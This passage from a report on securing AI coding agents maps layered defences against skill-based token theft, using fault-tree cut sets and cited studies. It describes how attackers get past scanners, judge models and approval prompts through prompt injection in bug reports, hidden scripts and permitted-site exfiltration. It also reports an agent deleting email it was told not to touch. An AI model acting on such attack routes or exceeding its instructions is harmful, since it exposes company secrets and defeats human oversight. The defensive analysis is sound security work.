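The 47% figure is free of this mistake but still too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, such as one rewriting a prompt before another checks it. Chance in the search probably also explains part of the gap. The two text filters blocked almost nothing in these attacks, yet 65% of requests got past both when the researchers attacked them separately, compared with 72% when they attacked the pair. A request counted towards the 65% only if two separate random searches both succeeded,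 so some requests dropped out by chance.

Stacking the safeguards also made the chatbot much less useful. Without them, it refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 different requests between them. When stacked, they refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. With the full stack, the chatbot answered two of another 400 harmless requests.

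These figures don't apply directly to agent skills because the chatbots were small and old, the attacks sought harmful answers rather than using prompt injection, and none of the safeguards was an enforced limit like a sandbox. The study is most useful for its method, especially its advice to attack the whole stack instead of calculating the stack's result from those of its separate layers.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's study also weakens one piece of support for Yang's findings. Yang notes that the overlap between judges resembles the correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 in an earlier version of the study. Alotaibi and Ahmed now say that an earlier version had a flaw that could make two searches identical, and so make the safeguards look more alike than they were.

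### What an adapting attacker changes

The engineers who studied N-version programming could assume that nobody was choosing the inputs, such as radar data, to make their programs fail. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that safeguards differ in this respect, because an attacker can look for whatever the layers have in common.

In Yang's study, 7 of 560 dangerous actions got past both the rules and Opus, a joint miss rate of 1.3%. An attacker who discovered one of those seven could use it every time. An attacker with no inside knowledge could still benefit from repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be nearly half.

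A layer that stops one kind of attack can also fail against another. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, the search assembled prompts from a fixed set of sentences, and only 3% got past the guard model. They then used a language model that read the chatbot's replies and rewrote its own prompts. It made about a thirtieth as many attempts, but 19% of them got past the guard, close to the 22% that succeeded against the chatbot with no safeguards. The guard's performance depended more on the kind of attack than any other layer's did, so the 3% figure alone would have been a poor reason to choose it. The April 2026 evaluation calls for the same caution, because the 5,000 attacks that its combination of weak defences withstood all came from a single attacking system.

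An attacker who adapts can also raise the enforced layer's miss rate in the worked example. The joint rate fell from 5% to 0.5% on the assumption that this layer would miss only 10% of the attacks that hijacked the model. Suppose the layer is a network allow-list, and it misses 10% because one test attack in ten happened to send the data through a permitted service such as GitHub. An attacker who learns this will use GitHub every time. The allow-list will then miss every attack that hijacks the model, and the joint rate will return to 5%.

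If the agent has no permitted route to the outside, an attacker cannot switch to another route or get the data out, however many times they hijack the model. When an enforced layer faces a determined attacker, whether any usable route remains open therefore matters more than the share of test attacks the layer blocks.

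## Mapping a whole stack and finding its gaps

A dependency map is a table of what each layer needs from the model, from people and from other layers. Phan's map covers the protections inside one English-assessment skill. A deployed agent has more layers than that, and some of them rely on each other. Mapping a whole stack takes six steps:

1. Name the harm, precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened.
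2. List the layers between the threat and that harm.
3. For each layer, record who starts the check, who performs it and who acts on the result.
4. Mark what the layer needs from the acting model, from a person and from other layers.
5. Remove each layer in turn and trace what that exposes.
6. Take each event that could disable several layers at once, remove everything it disables and see what is left.

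### A coding agent that holds a token

Suppose a small company uses a coding agent to publish new versions of its invoicing software. The agent uses a public skill to read recent code changes and bug reports, write release notes, and run a script that publishes the new version and its notes on a code-hosting site. The site accepts the release because the agent presents a token, a secret string that identifies the company. Any command the agent runs can read the token.

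During the day, a developer watches the agent work. At 2 a.m. every night, a scheduled job publishes a test version unattended. The job starts on a fresh machine and downloads the newest version of the skill. An unanswered prompt would stall the job, so the company has set the harness to accept all prompts at night.

The harm to map is the token reaching somebody outside the company. Seven protections bear on it:

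| Layer | Who starts it | Who performs it | Who acts on the result | Needs the acting model to comply? | Needs a person? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | The developer, by hand | A verification program | The developer | No | Yes | The publisher's genuine public key |
| Scanner | The install tool, at every download | Fixed rules and a second model | The install tool, which refuses flagged skills | No | No | Files that don't change after the scan |
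| Written rule against sharing secrets | The acting model | The acting model | The acting model | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Judge | The harness, before every command | A second model | The harness | No | For unclear cases | The approval prompt, and a command that shows what it will do |
| Approval prompt | The harness, for commands that no saved rule allows | The developer | The harness | No | Yes | Saved rules that aren't too broad |
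| Network allow-list | A proxy, for every connection | The proxy | The proxy | No | No | A sandbox that sends all traffic through the proxy |
| Log review | A security analyst, at 9 a.m. on weekdays | The analyst | The analyst, who can revoke the token | No | Yes | A log that records the theft |

Which layers count depends on how the harm is worded. If the harm is the token leaving, log review doesn't count, because the analyst can't stop that. Log review would count if the harm were a thief using the token to publish a tampered version, because the analyst might revoke the token first. But the analyst might be too late, since nobody would look at the log for 55 hours if the thief got the token during Saturday's 2 a.m. run.

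The log may not record the theft either. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Mitiga in which a skill copied a developer's entire codebase to an outside server. The attack took four user interactions and left the audit log empty. A fuller log would help only if the analyst knew which files and addresses the skill was supposed to use, and skill authors don't have to declare them.

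### Removing one layer at a time

Without the signature check, the scanner is the only layer that could keep an altered skill off the agent's machine. Without the scanner, a malicious skill with a valid signature gets installed, and the company has to catch the theft as it happens. Without the written rule, only the model's training discourages it from sending the token. Without the judge, nothing examines individual commands at night. Without the allow-list, an attacker can have the token sent to any server, not just the listed sites.

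Removing the approval prompt also weakens the judge, which uses the prompt to refer unclear commands to the developer. The company already has this gap every night, when the harness accepts the prompt automatically and unclear commands run.

### Three threats, by day and by night

In the first threat, an attacker takes over the account that distributes the skill and adds instructions to steal the token, but doesn't have the publisher's signing key. In another, the publisher is the attacker, so the signature is valid. In the last, the skill is honest, but one of the public bug reports it reads contains hidden instructions.

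| Threat | Layers that could stop it with a developer watching | Layers that could stop it at night |
|---|---|---|
| Altered skill | Signature check, scanner, written rule, judge, approval prompt, allow-list | Scanner, written rule, judge (clear cases only), allow-list |
| Signed but malicious skill | Scanner, written rule, judge, approval prompt, allow-list | Scanner, written rule, judge (clear cases only), allow-list |
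| Honest skill reading hostile text | Written rule, judge, approval prompt, allow-list | Written rule, judge (clear cases only), allow-list |

The signature check is missing from the night column because no developer is there to run it. Both installation checks are irrelevant to hostile text because they examine the skill, and the attack is in a bug report.

Every case has at least three layers, but it is hard to judge how much protection they provide without knowing which of them can fail together.

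### Applying the common causes

| Event | What it disables | What could still stop a signed but malicious skill by day |
|---|---|---|
| The acting model follows the attacker's text | Written rule | Scanner, judge, approval prompt, allow-list |
| Nobody is watching | Signature check, approval prompt, the judge's referrals | Scanner, written rule, judge (clear cases only), allow-list |
| The theft happens inside a script | Written rule, judge, approval prompt | Scanner, allow-list |
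| An attacker changes the harness's settings | Judge, approval prompt, allow-list | Scanner, written rule |

(The row for nobody watching shows what is left if the developer walks away during the day.)

In this stack, a hijacked model is the least damaging of these events because only one layer depends on the model's compliance. A harmful script does more damage because the model, the judge and the developer all see only the name of the skill's publishing script, not what it does. They are likely to let it run because the skill can't do its job without it.

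The settings matter because this company's harness keeps the judge's instructions, the saved approvals and the allow-list in one file in the project folder. Li and colleagues describe two flaws in Claude Code, disclosed by the security company Check Point in February 2026, that gave attackers opportunities of this kind. One let the settings in a downloaded project run commands before the user saw any request to trust the project. The other let the settings redirect the agent's traffic, including its login tokens, to an attacker's server. Anthropic had fixed both by the time of the disclosure. A map of the stack should still show who can write to the settings, because several layers may depend on who has that access.

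### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is any group of failures that can together make a system fail, which here means letting the harm through. It is minimal if no smaller group within it would be enough. The idea comes from fault tree analysis, which engineers at Bell Labs developed in the 1960s to study a ballistic missile. Ruijters and Stoelinga define cut sets this way in *Fault Tree Analysis* and give the example of a computer that has three memory units and can work with two. While the computer is in use, the failure of any two units stops it, so those two failures belong to a minimal cut set. A set containing all three isn't minimal, because the third failure makes no difference.

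For the signed but malicious skill, with a developer watching, six events matter:

| Event | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The scanner doesn't flag the skill |
| M | The acting model follows an instruction to send the token |
| J | The judge approves the command that sends it |
| P | The developer approves that command |
| H | The theft is hidden in a script that the skill needs for its normal work |
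| G | The token goes to an attacker's account on the permitted code-hosting site |

A hidden script gets past the written rule, the judge and the approval prompt, so H is an alternative to M, J and P. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe this way of adding a common cause to a fault tree, in which each failure it affects becomes "this failure or the common cause". The harm then happens if:

S and (M or H) and (J or H) and (P or H) and G

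If H happens, all three brackets are satisfied. If it doesn't, M, J and P must all happen. The expression therefore simplifies to:

S and G and (H or (M and J and P))

This gives two minimal cut sets:

- {S, G, H}: the scanner misses the skill, a script hides the theft and the token leaves through the permitted site.
- {S, G, M, J, P}: the scanner misses the skill, the model, the judge and the developer all let an openly harmful command through, and the token leaves through the permitted site.

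At night, P always happens because the harness accepts every prompt, and J becomes more likely because it now includes commands the judge was unsure about. The longer set therefore shrinks to {S, G, M, J}. The shorter set doesn't change, so watching the agent doesn't protect the company against a hidden script.

Short sets usually matter most. If each event had an independent 10% chance, the shorter daytime set would occur once in 1,000 attacks and the longer one once in 100,000. The shorter set would account for about 99% of the risk. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that, for this reason, analysts often look only for short sets.

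### Failures the attacker can choose

In a fault tree, basic events such as a memory unit breaking happen spontaneously. An attacker who writes the skill can decide to hide the theft in a script and to send the token to an account on the permitted site. H and G are then choices, and a developer should cross them out of the set to see what still has to go wrong:

| Threat | With a developer watching | At night |
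|---|---|---|
| Altered skill | Nobody runs the signature check, and the scanner misses the skill | The scanner misses the skill |
| Signed but malicious skill | The scanner misses the skill | The scanner misses the skill |
| Honest skill reading hostile text | The model follows the text, the judge approves the command and the developer approves it | The model follows the text, and the judge approves the command or is unsure |

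So although the company has seven layers, a well-prepared malicious publisher has to beat only the scanner. The publisher may be able to run the same scanner and revise the skill until it passes. The judge and the approval prompt still help against less careful attackers and the agent's own mistakes.

The cut sets also show that closing the route through the permitted site would help most, because all these attacks use it. Adding another check on commands would help less. The allow-list can't close this route because it doesn't distinguish between accounts on the same site.

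The company could instead move the token from the agent to a separate release program, which would publish whatever the agent prepared. None of the three threats could then get the token through the agent, but the company would have another program to build and maintain. A hijacked agent could still give that program a tampered version of the software to publish, which is a different harm and needs its own map. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) point out in *Fault Tree Handbook* that a design change prompted by an analysis creates a new system, which engineers must then analyse.

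### Six recurring gaps

The same few gaps turn up in many stacks:

| Gap | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to run the check | Have the install tool run it every time and refuse skills that fail | Unsigned skills stop working, and somebody has to manage the publishers' keys |
| A component that may have been misled delivers the warning | Have the harness write the warning from its own records and send it directly to a person | Extra software, and somebody to receive the warnings |
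| An approval covers more than the person saw | Limit approvals to particular files, destinations and kinds of action | More prompts, and less attention to each |
| The version that runs isn't the version someone checked | Tie approval to a hash, fix the versions of libraries and keep all instructions inside the package | A review for every update, and slower security fixes |
| Parts are safe alone but harmful together | Check installed skills as a set, and give each its own sandbox and keys | More checks with every new skill, and skills that can't easily share work |
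| Two layers each leave a case to the other | Assign every such case to one of them, and refuse the action if nobody answers | Jobs that stop, and tests to repeat on every platform |

The company's signature check has this gap because it relies on a developer remembering to run it. If the install tool did the check, it would run automatically, including at night, and would stop the altered skill even if the scanner missed it. OWASP recommends that installers reject all unsigned skills, but this would also block useful public skills whose authors haven't signed them.

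**Scanners that run as skills.** Some security scanners are themselves skills, so the model has to load them, run them and report the results. Another skill may already have influenced the model, which could make its warnings unreliable. According to OWASP, attackers exploited people's trust in Skill Defender, an early scanner skill on ClawHub, and some other scanner skills were malicious. OWASP recommends treating the results of such scanners as advisory and never relying on one alone.

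Some approvals give an agent more access than its task needs. OWASP cites the case of Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, who asked an OpenClaw agent to review her inbox without taking any action. The agent deleted a large amount of email before anyone stopped it. Her request ruled out deletion but the agent's permissions allowed it, so the limit depended on the model's compliance. Read-only access would have enforced that limit.

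Li and colleagues propose that users approve each kind of action separately when they install a skill, as they do for apps on Android phones. They warn that this can lead to approval fatigue, as it did in early versions of Android. A company can avoid some of this fatigue by having an administrator set the limits once for everyone.

**Versions that differ.** AIR's test and the skills.sh campaign both exploited this gap. Li and colleagues report that AIR also scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 (12.5%) relied on outside instructions that somebody could change later. For these skills, a hash of the package doesn't cover everything the agent will read.

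Libraries with no fixed version create the same problem. The security company SafeDep demonstrated this with a library that was harmless, or didn't exist yet, when the skill was reviewed, so no reviewer could have found the malicious code.

Li and colleagues suggest reducing the work of reviewing updates by asking for approval again only when a change is large enough to affect the skill's behaviour. The threshold would be hard to set, because the attacker who copied the PowerPoint skill added only three lines.

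Staying on an old version is also risky. OWASP cites a count of 12,812 OpenClaw installations that attackers could have taken over through known flaws. A company that pins its versions therefore needs a quick way to approve security updates.

Harmful combinations can arise between agents as well as between skills. Phan cites Chang and colleagues (2026), who tested GPT-4o on an email task with a malicious message. Attacks succeeded 2% to 4% of the time against a single agent and 72% to 80% when several agents shared the work. A company that maps each agent separately would miss this risk. Separate sandboxes can stop one skill from picking up files that another leaves behind, but they also block legitimate uses of those files.

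**Cases that each layer leaves to the other.** In the example, the judge sends doubtful commands to the developer, but the night settings accept every prompt on the assumption that the judge has already blocked anything dangerous. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but together they let doubtful commands run at night without review. The company could fix this by refusing doubtful commands at night, though some harmless releases would then fail.

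The allowed-tools field can create the same gap if a reviewer approves a skill in Claude Code and the company then runs it on Anthropic's agent toolkit, which ignores the field. Li and colleagues argue that a restriction like this can be worse than none, because it gives people false confidence. OWASP offers a tool that compares a skill's description before and after a move to another platform and highlights any lost restrictions. The tool shows whether the restrictions are still in the description, but a company still has to test whether the new platform enforces them.

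### Comparison with two published lists

OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* lists ten risks, with attack scenarios and mitigations for each. It rates the severity of two as critical, four as high and four as medium.

Li and colleagues published a threat taxonomy in April 2026 and later revised it. It has seven categories containing 19 attack scenarios, grouped by what the attack achieves: getting a skill installed and trusted, doing harm while the skill runs, or spreading to later sessions and other agents. It also records whether each scenario results from the skill standard, particular products or the way people distribute skills. Developers can mitigate nine of the 19 scenarios without changing the standard, while eight require a change to it. The other two, malicious instructions written into a skill and copies that survive after a registry removes the original, have no known solution.

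The two lists overlap with the six gaps, but not completely:

| Gap | Closest risk in OWASP's list | Closest scenario in Li and colleagues' taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to run the check | No Governance | None |
| A misled component delivers the warning | Poor Scanning, for scanner skills | None |
| An approval covers more than the person saw | Over-Privileged Skills | Consent Gap |
| The running version differs | Update Drift | Post-Installation Modification, Deferred Dependency, Remote Code Fetch |
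| Parts are harmful only together | None | Prompt Infection, for groups of agents |
| Two layers each leave a case to the other | Cross-Platform Reuse | Unenforced Declaration |

The two lists start from attacks and give ways to prevent them, whereas the mapping procedure starts from a harm to one company and identifies which protections would still work. Neither list has a separate entry for running an agent unattended, although that changes how effective several protections are.

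General severity ratings can also be misleading for a particular deployment. OWASP rates Poor Scanning as a medium risk, but in the example it is the most serious weakness, because the scanner is the only protection that could keep a careful malicious publisher from getting the token.

However, the lists cover attacks that someone drawing a map might forget. OWASP warns that if a harness uses an unsafe program to read the header of SKILL.md, the header can run code. This would happen as the skill loads, before the judge or the developer sees any command. Li and colleagues include attacks in which a skill writes instructions into AGENTS.md that keep influencing the agent after the user has deleted the skill. The invented company's map covers neither attack. It makes sense to draw the map first and then go through both lists to check whether any entry adds a threat, a common cause or a route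 that the map lacks.

The lists are also better for deciding who should make a repair. A company can tie approvals to a hash in its own install tool, but Li and colleagues classify this check as a change to the standard because otherwise it protects only the companies that build it.

### What a map cannot show

The map doesn't show how often each failure happens. It would look the same if the company replaced a scanner that catches 98% of malicious skills with one that catches 22%, roughly the range in *MalSkillBench*. Engineers often assign a probability to each failure in a fault tree and multiply the probabilities within each cut set, which assumes that the failures are independent. When failures strongly depend on each other, Vesely and colleagues consider the results useful for comparing designs but not for estimating the actual risk.

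**Dependencies nobody listed.** Ruijters and Stoelinga explain that software can't find common causes from a fault tree alone, because these causes depend on things outside the tree. Experts have to look for them, in a process that Ruijters and Stoelinga call "quite informal". What the experts find also depends on where they stop looking. Vesely and colleagues use the example of a telephone. If the bell is too quiet, you need to examine only the telephone and its surroundings, but if there is static on the line, you have to look much further away. The invented company's map stops at the skill's download, so it doesn't cover how well the publisher protects the signing key.

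More seriously, the map omits the release notes that the agent writes and publishes. Text hidden in a bug report could persuade the agent to include the token in them, and the judge and the developer would see only the usual command to publish a release. Unless somebody read the notes closely first, the attack would succeed if the model alone failed, even by day, when, according to the earlier table, the judge and the developer would have to fail too.

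The map left out this route because it listed the release notes as the agent's work, not as a way for data to leave. Someone who didn't draw the map might notice the route more easily. The company could also give the agent a fake token and have a tester try to extract it by any means. Moving the real token to a separate release program would have closed this route too, even though nobody had listed it.
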